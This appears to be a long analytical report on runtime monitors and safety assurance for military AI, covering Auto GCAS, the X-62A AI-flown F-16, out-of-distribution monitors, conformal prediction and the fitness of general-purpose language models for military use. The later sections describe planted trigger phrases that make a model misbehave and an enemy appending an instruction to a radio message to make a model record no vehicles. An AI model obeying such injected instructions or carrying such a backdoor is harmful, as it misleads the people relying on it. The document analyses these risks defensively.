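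Engineers must also show that the monitor detects every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions, and that no network failure can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think isolation could protect the monitor from network failures, but they are unsure whether such complete detection is feasible, or whether a network can reach level C at all.

Their doubt about detection is less serious for a limit like the minefield's edge. The monitor can't recognise every bad steering command, but it doesn't need to, because any series of commands that takes the vehicle towards the mines must first bring it to the 44-metre line, and the monitor can measure that distance.

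### Twelve F-16s

The best-known military example is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service with the US Air Force in late 2014. Here the untrusted component is the human pilot, who may pass out or become disoriented in a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

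Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to predict a collision. At the last moment, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, the jet would have lost at least another 900 feet for each second of delay.

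Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the ground-collision avoidance system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2 December 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

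The saves are impressive evidence, but counting them leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters. If the trials were independent, that supports a claim of fewer than one failure in about 550 recoveries. Engineers could also specify the manoeuvre and check the program, which gave them further grounds for confidence. The system has an easier task than most military software, because the terrain it must avoid is stationary and undisguised.

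### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, has flown with learned components treated as the untrusted part of the system. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The flights were part of the DARPA programme that had earlier run the AlphaDogfight Trials, and they led to the first dogfights between an AI-flown jet and a crewed F-16.

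The crew had several layers of protection. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the developers added them before live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Shield AI, one of the AI suppliers, also put its software through a structured series of tests before live flights, according to its case study *Autonomy for the World*.

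An older system of "safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, backed up these precautions. Theaviation news service The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves.

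The safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the same for the flights leading up to the dogfights. It counts 21 of these flights, whereas Kohler appears to include the dogfights in the 21. Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, adds that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. By contrast, the earlier AlphaDogfight agent made head-on attacks that would have broken the rules for training flights.

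Even so, 21 flights without a pilot's intervention would support only the claim that pilots need to intervene in fewer than about one flight in eight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so they didn't all test the same system. Kohler doesn't report the number of automatic safety trips, which would better measure how often the AI approached a limit.

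The automatic layers mattered because a pilot might have had no time to react. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision.

In September 2024 the X-62A also tested a method based on barrier functions, called Guardrails, with a human pilot at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it blends two commands:

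command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the pilot has control. It is 1 at the limit, where the backup, a level 180-degree turn, takes over completely. The software measures the margin by simulating that turn from the aircraft's current position.

The researchers set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a range of 0.2 to 4 g, and a geofence, a map boundary the aircraft must not cross. The pilot tried to break these limits over five flights and 14 tests. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the geofence but exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because the software used a simplified model of how the jet responds to commands. The jet also bobbed near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A larger margin would prevent the small violations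 but give the pilot less freedom.

The same approach has so far controlled a neural network only in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a model of the X-62A. Real tests of related methods are under way. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes trials of safety rules that stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. In July 2026 the Air Force and DARPA announced the first flight of an otherwise standard F-16 that an AI agent can fly. Its pilot can switch between human and AI control, according to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026).

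### Nobody has a simpler judge of targets

A separate instrument can measure altitude, distance and g-force, as well as the distance to a no-fire zone, such as the area around a hospital. Suppose an armed version of the patrol aircraft fires at a vehicle with a missile that takes 20 seconds to arrive and can't be diverted after launch. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second could travel 300 metres in that time. The monitor must therefore block any launch against a vehicle within 300 metres of the zone, plus a margin for the blast and the missile's error.

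Now suppose the classifier mistakes a bus for a tank two kilometres from the hospital. The aircraft is in the approved area, at the right height, and has a missile left, so every check passes and the missile hits the bus. The backup action, holding fire, is simple enough, and so is the switch. But the army lacks a trusted monitor that can tell a bus from a tank, because nobody can write a simple program to do that.

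A second network could check the first, but engineers would have just as much trouble verifying it, and it might make the same mistakes. Fenn and colleagues describe a similar circularity, in which engineers need trusted perception to check perception. Even perfect recognition wouldn't establish that a vehicle is a lawful target, because that can depend on how people are using it. A monitor could still veto an attack on an object too short to be a tank, but it wouldn't protect a bus, which would pass that check.

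Collision avoidance is easier than weapon targeting because a car only needs to establish that something is in the way to brake, whereas a weapon has to distinguish between the things in its way. A road accident in Arizona illustrates this. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed its own automatic braking, but it had been disabled in favour of Uber's system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

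### Shared sensors

A monitor can fail with the network if both rely on the same sensor. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals, both may calculate a position a kilometre from the true one, and the monitor will let the aircraft cross the boundary. Shared software causes the same problem. Fenn and colleagues warn that if the monitor receives data that the network's software has already processed, that software must be as trustworthy as the monitor.

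Separate sensors for the monitor are the obvious remedy, but Fenn and colleagues cite the objection that the main system will usually have better sensors, so the monitor might do better to share them. The right choice depends on the limit the monitor enforces. An aircraft can have two good, independent ways to measure its height, but to check its position without satellites it might rely on inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own movements and becomes less accurate with time. If the error grows by a kilometre an hour, the monitor must add 500 metres to its margin after half an hour.

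### Needless switching

Cautious assumptions also make the monitor intervene when it doesn't need to. If the vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, it could stop in 29 metres, but the monitor will still overrule the network 44 metres from the minefield. On a road that bends away 35 metres short of the minefield, the monitor would brake on every trip at that speed, even if the network always took the bend correctly.

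Frequent false interventions give crews a reason to switch the monitor off. Auto GCAS reduces this risk by waiting until the last moment to intervene, so pilots can still fly low on purpose. But waiting leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted manoeuvre. Fenn and colleagues advise designers to consider how often the backup will be in control. If the backup flies the aircraft for a third of each mission, the air force relies on the simpler system for a third of its results.

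In war, an enemy can provoke these interventions. If a fighter's monitor keeps the aircraft at least 1,000 feet from all others, a cheap drone could force the fighter to turn away. A limit that keeps crews safe in practice fights might therefore be a poor choice for combat, and someone has to decide how much collision risk to accept there.

### When no fallback is safe

Runtime assurance assumes that at least one available action is safe. A ship's missile defences may have four seconds to classify an approaching object as a missile or an airliner. Holding fire could let a missile sink the ship, and firing could kill an airliner's passengers. A simple backup can carry out either action, but neither can be assumed safe until the object is identified.

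Even in the air, a fallback that is safe in a test may be dangerous in combat. Aerospace America reports that in 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on AI agents that manoeuvre the X-62A to avoid missiles. Stabilising the jet when an agent approaches a limit makes sense over a test range, but if a real missile were chasing the jet, flying straight and level might be the most dangerous thing it could do.

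Some fallbacks are also safe only for a limited time. An aircraft can return to base only while it has enough fuel, so the monitor must treat the fuel needed for the return as another boundary and trigger the return before the aircraft reaches it, even if nothing else has gone wrong.

Handing control to a person takes time too. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), a hazard analysis, describes flight tests planned with enough space between the aircraft for a safety pilot to recover from a violation. The Air Force expects to buy more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft, which will have no safety pilot on board. If a remote operator needed two seconds to take over the vehicle near the minefield, the handover would have to begin 80 metres from the boundary instead of 44. If the enemy jammed the radio link, the operator couldn't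 take over at all, so the vehicle would still need its own fallback.

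## Can a monitor tell when the component should not be trusted?

An operator or a backup can take over only if something prompts the change, and a classifier that mistakes a bus for a tank gives no warning. A runtime monitor can raise an alarm when it detects signs that the classifier is likely to be wrong, such as poor light, an unusual image or abnormal activity inside the network. The monitor doesn't need to recognise tanks itself, which no simple program can do.

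### Three monitors on a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) divide runtime monitors into three kinds: those that check the operating conditions, those that look for unfamiliar inputs and those that look for likely errors. They built one of each for a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

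The operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with an approved approach. Among other limits, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and banked by no more than 10 degrees. These are simple rules about measured quantities, so engineers can verify the monitor by ordinary methods.

The unfamiliar-input monitor calculates four properties of each picture before the network processes it: brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy, which measures how varied the pixels are. The researchers worked out the usual range of each property from the training pictures, leaving out extreme values such as the outermost 1%. The monitor counts a picture as unfamiliar if any of the four values falls outside its range.

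The error monitor checks the numbers in the network's last layer before its output. To build it, the researchers recorded these numbers for training pictures that the network got right. They sorted the records into groups and noted the lowest and highest value of each number in each group. These ranges form the group's "box". If the numbers for a new picture don't fit inside any box, the monitor rejects the network's answer.

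The researchers then tried the monitors on 2,212 artificial pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures, under a strict rule for how closely its box had to match the runway. The middle three columns of the table are percentages of all pictures, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
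|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Likely errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on 18% of the pictures that all three monitors accepted. Only the error monitor did much better than chance. Another reason to use the operating-conditions monitor is that it keeps the network within the conditions its owners approved, whether or not the network would have performed well outside them.

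Dario and colleagues also damaged the pictures with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness. In the thickest fog, the unfamiliar-input monitor caught nearly all of the network's errors, but it rejected 95% of all pictures. With the mildest noise, it rejected almost every picture, although the network was right on 68% of them. With medium "frosted" blur, it caught fewer than one error in six, presumably because that blur left the four measurements within their usual ranges. The error monitor caught far fewer of the errors on most of the damaged pictures.

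The researchers chose a simple method for unfamiliar inputs, so better ones may exist. They accept that the monitors reject many damaged pictures, because such damage is rare in practice, but conclude that the monitors still reject too many good answers for safety-critical use. An army has less reason to accept rejecting so many damaged pictures, since fog or smoke can cover a battlefield for days.

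### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a detector by using known labels for which pictures came from outside the original data. In 18 tests, the unfamiliar pictures showed kinds of object that the network had never learned. The detector rejected every unfamiliar picture, but in most of these tests it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of familiar ones.

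A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would also reject correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of a set of test pictures, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. Someone has to decide whether the brightened pictures count as unfamiliar. Rejecting them loses four correct answers for each wrong one, and accepting them leaves one answer in five wrong. The researchers therefore recommend judging monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch.

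Many detectors take their evidence from the classifier itself, for example by treating a low top score as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this can't work reliably, because a classifier learns only what separates its own categories. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Given one dog and one familiar picture, a common detector rated the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%. The network had never needed to learn how dogs differ from cats. Larger models and more data didn't remove the problem.

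The vehicle classifier could fail in the same way with an armoured bulldozer. If it learned to recognise tanks by their tracks and steel plates, it may give the bulldozer a high score, and the monitor would raise no alarm. Low scores can also mislead. A distant tank in haze may get a low score because it is hard to classify, even though it resembles the training examples.

Other monitors check whether an answer makes sense. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance*, a 2025 paper on a vision-based landing system, describes a network that locates a runway's corners and a monitor that compares them with the runway's known shape. The monitor can detect an impossible set of corners without knowing where the aircraft is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking for the internal features on which the network's good predictions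 rely, and discarding a prediction when they are missing, however confident the network is. This would extend monitoring beyond inputs and outputs to the network's internal representation of the scene, which is a third target for monitoring in the European aviation regulator's guidance.

A monitor for a vehicle classifier could compare the measured length of a supposed tank with the known length of that type of tank. This would catch some buses misclassified as tanks, but an enemy can build a decoy of the right length.

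### What theory rules out

Most detectors reduce each picture to a single score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier proof that every such detector has blind spots if different pictures can get the same score. Some collections of unfamiliar pictures will have exactly the same distribution of scores as familiar ones, so the detector flags them no more often than it wrongly flags familiar pictures. For instance, a monitor of average brightness can't distinguish a field with a grey tank from the same field with a grey bus of equal size.

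Jaziri and colleagues use many measurements instead of one, which also helps identify the kind of change. This matters because a noisy picture may only need cleaning up, while a new type of vehicle may call for retraining.

More measurements don't make detection possible in every case. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that under several sets of conditions no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably, though they note that some of those conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that learning can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because a finite set of training examples doesn't reveal where the familiar region ends.

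Garov and Chaudhuri proved that a detector can still learn to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones if a known minimum distance separates them, although there may be no fixed limit on the number of examples it needs. They suggest that detectors do fairly well on standard tests because the test data have helpful properties of this sort. A camouflaged tank is a harder case, because the enemy is trying to make it look like ordinary scenery.

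### A set of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction avoids asking whether an input is unfamiliar. It turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels, which grows when the classifier is unsure, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. If C(x) is the set for picture x, y is the true label and α is the error rate the engineers will accept, then

P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

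Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how to build the set. Suppose a version of the vehicle classifier divides a total score of 1 among tank, tractor, bus and lorry, and the army wants 90% coverage, so α is 0.1. Engineers take 500 labelled pictures that were not in the training data. For each, they calculate 1 minus the score of the true label, which is large when the classifier is badly wrong. They then take the 451st smallest result, since 501 × 0.9 rounds up to 451.

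If that value is 0.85, the set for a new picture includes every label with a score of at least 0.15. A vehicle that scores 0.55 for tank, 0.30 for tractor, 0.10 for bus and 0.05 for lorry gets the set {tank, tractor}. A monitor could accept sets with one label and raise an alarm for the rest.

The guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, because a poor classifier produces larger sets. But *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes clear that the guarantee is an average over all pictures. If one vehicle in twenty is armoured, the sets could contain the right label for 94% of civilian vehicles and only 14% of armoured ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%. Sets with only one label can also be wrong more often than average. If 700 of 1,000 pictures get a single label and all 100 errors fall among them, one accepted answer in seven is wrong.

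Engineers can calibrate the method separately for each type of vehicle if they have enough pictures of each. Without further assumptions, they can't get a useful guarantee for every individual picture. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites proofs that the only general way to guarantee coverage for each picture is to return every possible label. The method also has to return every label if engineers require 99.9% coverage but have fewer than 999 calibration pictures.

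The most serious limitation for military use is that the method assumes new pictures resemble the calibration pictures. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states this condition formally as exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new picture in among the calibration pictures would not change any probabilities. If the enemy covers its tanks with netting after the calibration, the condition fails and the 90% guarantee no longer applies. Some versions of the method handle changing data, but the version for a change of scenery needs an estimate of how much more or less common each kind of picture has become.

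Conformal prediction suits runway detection better, because runways aren't concealed. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) use it to enlarge the box around a runway so that the box usually contains the whole runway. The next stage of the landing system needs at least three of the runway's corners to work out the aircraft's position. To cover all four sides 90% of the time, they set the margin on each side to be large enough 97.5% of the time. They also have to keep the box small, because an oversized box makes the corners harder to locate precisely.

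It is less clear how much these sets help people. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the sets' value to human decisions "remains elusive", because a coverage guarantee may have little to do with what the person needs to decide. An operator who sees {tank, bus} knows that the classifier is unsure, but not which label is more likely.

### Why most alarms would be false

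Suppose the vehicle classifier processes 10,000 images, of which 100 (1%) are unfamiliar. A monitor catches 95% of the unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of its 590 alarms are correct. At one image a second, the operator would get an alarm every 17 seconds on average for almost three hours.

The monitor does worse if the aim is to catch the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 40% of unfamiliar images and 2% of familiar ones. It then makes 40 errors on unfamiliar images and 198 on familiar ones. The monitor flags 38 of the 40, and about 10 of the 198 by chance, so it catches only a fifth of all errors, and only one alarm in twelve points to an error.

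Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but in practice it then also misses more unfamiliar images. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of familiar images while still catching the same share of unfamiliar ones.

A sudden rise in the number of alarms is more informative than a single alarm, which may be poor evidence. If the enemy starts using netting and 20% of images become unfamiliar, the same monitor raises 2,300 alarms per 10,000 images, and 83% of them are right. Guérin and colleagues mention counting unfamiliar inputs over time as a way to detect a fall in performance. The army could stop using the classifier after such a rise, which would be much easier than judging each alarm separately.

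A rise can also have a harmless cause, such as the first snow of winter. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that, without labels, no rule can always distinguish a drift in ordinary inputs from the arrival of abnormal inputs that resemble the more unusual ordinary ones. A monitor that automatically adjusts to snow might therefore also adjust to camouflage, so someone has to label a sample of the flagged pictures.

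### A drone that has to land

The value of an alarm also depends on what the system does next. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) measured this for a drone that fails over a city. By default, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, possibly above a busy road. In the study, a neural network instead labelled roads, buildings, cars and vegetation in a picture from the drone's camera, and software picked a landing spot. A monitor could reject the spot, and the software would then try its next choice. If the monitor rejected every spot, the drone used the parachute.

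Each outcome had a hazard score from 0, for safe, to 1, for a spot that contained a road, car or building. On 70 pictures, the network's choices lowered the average hazard by 0.50 compared with the default. The simplest monitor ran the network again on a small patch around each spot at full camera resolution, which lowered the hazard by a further 0.14.

A stricter monitor also rejected a spot if the network was undecided between a safe and an unsafe label. It caught 90% of unsafe spots instead of 82%, which made it better by the usual measure. But it also rejected 19% of safe spots instead of 11%, and its benefit fell to 0.12. When a simulated camera fault shifted some pixels, the stricter monitor again caught more unsafe spots, but its benefit was only 0.05, compared with 0.13 for the simple monitor. On brightened pictures, however, the stricter monitor had the greater benefit.

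Monitoring can also be slow. Another monitor ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off to see how much the answers varied. This raised the time per picture from two seconds to about 35 and added almost no benefit. One engineer whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed raised a similar concern about cars, which have little spare computing power, and suggested that a monitor might need its own device.

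### After the alarm

The obvious response to an alarm is to ask a person, which works best when the person has time and a better view than the classifier. An operator who gets an alarm every 17 seconds has neither the time nor much reason to take each one seriously. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes how operators who keep getting advice they can't understand in time may start to ignore it, or may accept it without understanding it.

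Their analysis presents a design method with an invented air traffic example, so it doesn't show how often either happens. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. After an aircraft's crew declared a fuel emergency, a busy controller missed a chance to land it earlier. No AI adviser was involved, but the incident shows that workload alone can cause a trained person to make a mistake. The Patriot losses in Iraq are stronger evidence of over-reliance, because the crews had trained to trust the system.

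A monitor can make over-reliance worse, because operators may take its silence as confirmation that the classifier is right. In the example above, the monitor raised no alarm for four-fifths of the classifier's errors. To counter this, operators could identify a vehicle before they see the classifier's answer, though this gives up much of the time the classifier was meant to save. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept.

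If the enemy jams the link, an armed aircraft can't refer the decision to a person, but it could hold fire whenever its monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the classifier labels 100 vehicles as tanks, the monitor raises an alarm about each one, and 20 are really civilian. Holding fire would spare the 20 civilian vehicles but let 80 tanks drive on, perhaps towards friendly troops. The law limits how freely a commander can weigh those numbers. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, so ignoring an alarm would be hard to defend if there was time for another look.

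Enemy commanders who know that the aircraft won't attack anything unfamiliar can exploit that rule. They no longer need to make a tank look like a lorry or a bush, because any paint or netting that the monitor detects as unfamiliar will protect it.

Carrying on despite the alarm is sometimes the least bad choice. On the unarmed patrol aircraft it does little harm, because the software can mark the box as doubtful and let the operator decide when to look. The choice is harder for the ship with four seconds to stop a missile. Most of the monitor's alarms may be false, but an airliner can look unfamiliar to a network trained on missiles, and then the alarm may be the only warning the crew gets. The navy has to choose a rule before the ship sails, and a rule that suits open ocean may be wrong near a civilian air route.

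## Can a general-purpose model have an intended function?

A large language model has no particular intended function when its developers release it, unlike a ship's missile classifier, which has one even if nobody can specify it fully. Developers first train the language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. No headquarters needs a text predictor, so the training objective can't serve as the intended function. Users determine the function when they type a request, and it may change with the next request.

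### New jobs without new software

Suppose a brigade's staff installs a language model to summarise patrol reports. An officer later pastes in an intercepted enemy message and asks whether the sender is planning an attack. The model answers, although nobody has tested or approved this use. If the model were part of an autonomous weapon, the US directive would require a new senior review for a substantial change of mission. That rule does not cover an office tool, even when a commander acts on its answer.

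People can misuse the vehicle classifier's flags too, but the classifier only turns a picture into a score. Language models accept any text, and many also accept pictures. Most generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Innocuity, the requirement that a product's unrequested parts do no unacceptable harm, is also much harder to show for a language model, because the brigade didn't ask for most of what the model can do.

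Developers also replace their models quickly. In May 2026 Judge Gregory Katsas heard arguments about military use of Anthropic's language model, Claude. He remarked that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An evaluation of one model may therefore provide little information about the model in use a few months later.

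### What armed forces do with them

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In April, an appeals court wrote that the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used it "in connection with various military operations" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The department has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

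Permission doesn't prove use, but the court record also includes a senior official's complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. Use was probably going to grow anyway, since President Trump directed the armed forces in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

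Israel's use is closer to targeting. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) cites an Associated Press investigation in describing how Israeli forces use general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, which then help to identify targets. Commentators often group this use with Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that recommend targets, but *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) notes that those are not general-purpose models. The same paper also describes products for sale, such as a Primer Technologies platform that the company advertises as automatically writing targeting reports from public sources. Because an advertisement shows what a company hopes to sell, it is weaker evidence than a court record.

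### The case against

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, with Meredith Whittaker of the messaging company Signal, have made the most thorough case that general-purpose models don't meet the standards for safety-critical military systems. Their argument starts from engineering practice, where "safe" means acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. An aviation regulator, for example, approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and has no test for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a high score on a set of puzzles doesn't show that a model can help choose targets.

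Khlaaf and colleagues next raise traceability, the ability to follow every part of a product back through its development. A commercial model learns from text gathered across the web and from the ratings of many workers, and its makers can't fully trace either. Someone could plant examples that make the model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, and tests without that phrase would miss the problem. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it "may be impossible" to guarantee that these models are secure enough for military deployment. A model built only for military use would give its owners more control over the data, but Khlaaf and colleagues think it would still be inaccurate and open to some of the same attacks.

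Errors also accumulate when one model's output becomes another's input. If a system transcribes a phone call, translates it and matches the speaker to a name, and each step is right 95% of the time, all three are right only about 86% of the time if their errors are independent. Khlaaf and West compare such systems with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to grade safety functions. The weakest level allows one failure in 10 to 100 demands, and the strictest allows one in 10,000 to 100,000. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably.

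Their premise that deep neural networks can't solve tasks outside the distribution of their training data looks too strong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) points to AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. That progress is hard to reconcile with a complete inability to handle anything new. But a mathematician can check a proof, and nobody is trying to deceive the model about the equations. An intelligence officer often has no comparable way to check the model's output and faces adversaries who are trying to deceive it. The argument about general benchmarks doesn't depend on this premise.

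### Giving the function to an application

Defenders of general-purpose models can accept that safety is a property of a specific application, and build a narrow application that uses the model. Engineers give that application an intended function, fix its inputs and outputs, and test it. The model itself then needs no intended function, just as a computer chip needs none. Khlaaf and West similarly insist that assessments address specific uses. Richard, Frase and colleagues took a comparable view of AI agents in military command.

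For the brigade, such an application could copy the facts from a patrol report into a form. The table compares this application with an open assistant that runs on the same model.

| | Open assistant | Patrol-report application |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any text or picture | One report from the brigade's own patrols, up to 300 words |
| Tools | Web search, files, email | None |
| Output | Any text | A form with four fields: time, place, vehicle type and number |
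| Right answer | Depends on the request | The entries on which two trained clerks agree |
| Version | Whatever the maker currently supplies | One fixed model, with fixed instructions and settings |
| New use | Type a new request | Build and test another application |

Testers can now count errors. About 3,000 reports without a mistake would support a claim of fewer than one error in a thousand on similar reports. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in 10,000, the highest error rate allowed at the strictest integrity level, would take about 30,000 reports, which is a lot of clerical work but possible. An ordinary program can also check that every number on the form appears in the report. It would catch an invented map reference, but not two numbers entered in the wrong fields. It would also reject a correct "12" if the patrol wrote "a dozen", so a clerk would have to check the rejected forms.

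The narrow output limits the harm from faults that testing misses. Even if somebody has planted a trigger phrase, the model can't send an email or open a file. At worst, it can produce a false form. That may still do serious harm if an artillery battery fires at the map reference, so the brigade would need an independent check before anyone used the form for targeting.

Specifying the input matters just as much. The brigade's own patrols have no reason to mislead the model, but an application that reads intercepted messages lets the enemy write part of its input. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can reliably construct text that makes models give wrong answers or ignore their restrictions. For example, an enemy might end a radio message with an instruction to record no vehicles.

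A narrow application isn't necessarily fit for use, as the Israeli example illustrates. "Translate this Arabic phone call" is a narrow task with a fairly clear right answer, but Khlaaf and West cite evidence that general-purpose models perform poorly in Arabic, and a mistranslated word could help to put a person on a target list. When the function is clear, testers can find out that a model performs it badly, but the army then has to act on the result.

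The approach also removes some of the reason for buying a general-purpose model, which is that staff can use it for jobs nobody foresaw. If the brigade wants fifty applications and tests each on 3,000 cases, each new model requires 150,000 labelled results, or 600,000 a year if a new model arrives every three months. Testers can reuse the cases and automate some of the marking, but for many jobs the brigade would probably do better to keep an older model it has already tested.

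### Right once, or right every time

A staff that uses the same application every day needs it to be right consistently, and most benchmarks don't measure that. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising. The questions form 136 groups of four closely related versions. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, without giving them tools. They estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers out of 16.

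If a model answers one question correctly on c of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. Five right answers out of six give 5/15, so a model with 83% accuracy on a question gets a consistency score of only 33%. Multiplying the scores for the four versions gives the score for the group.

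| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
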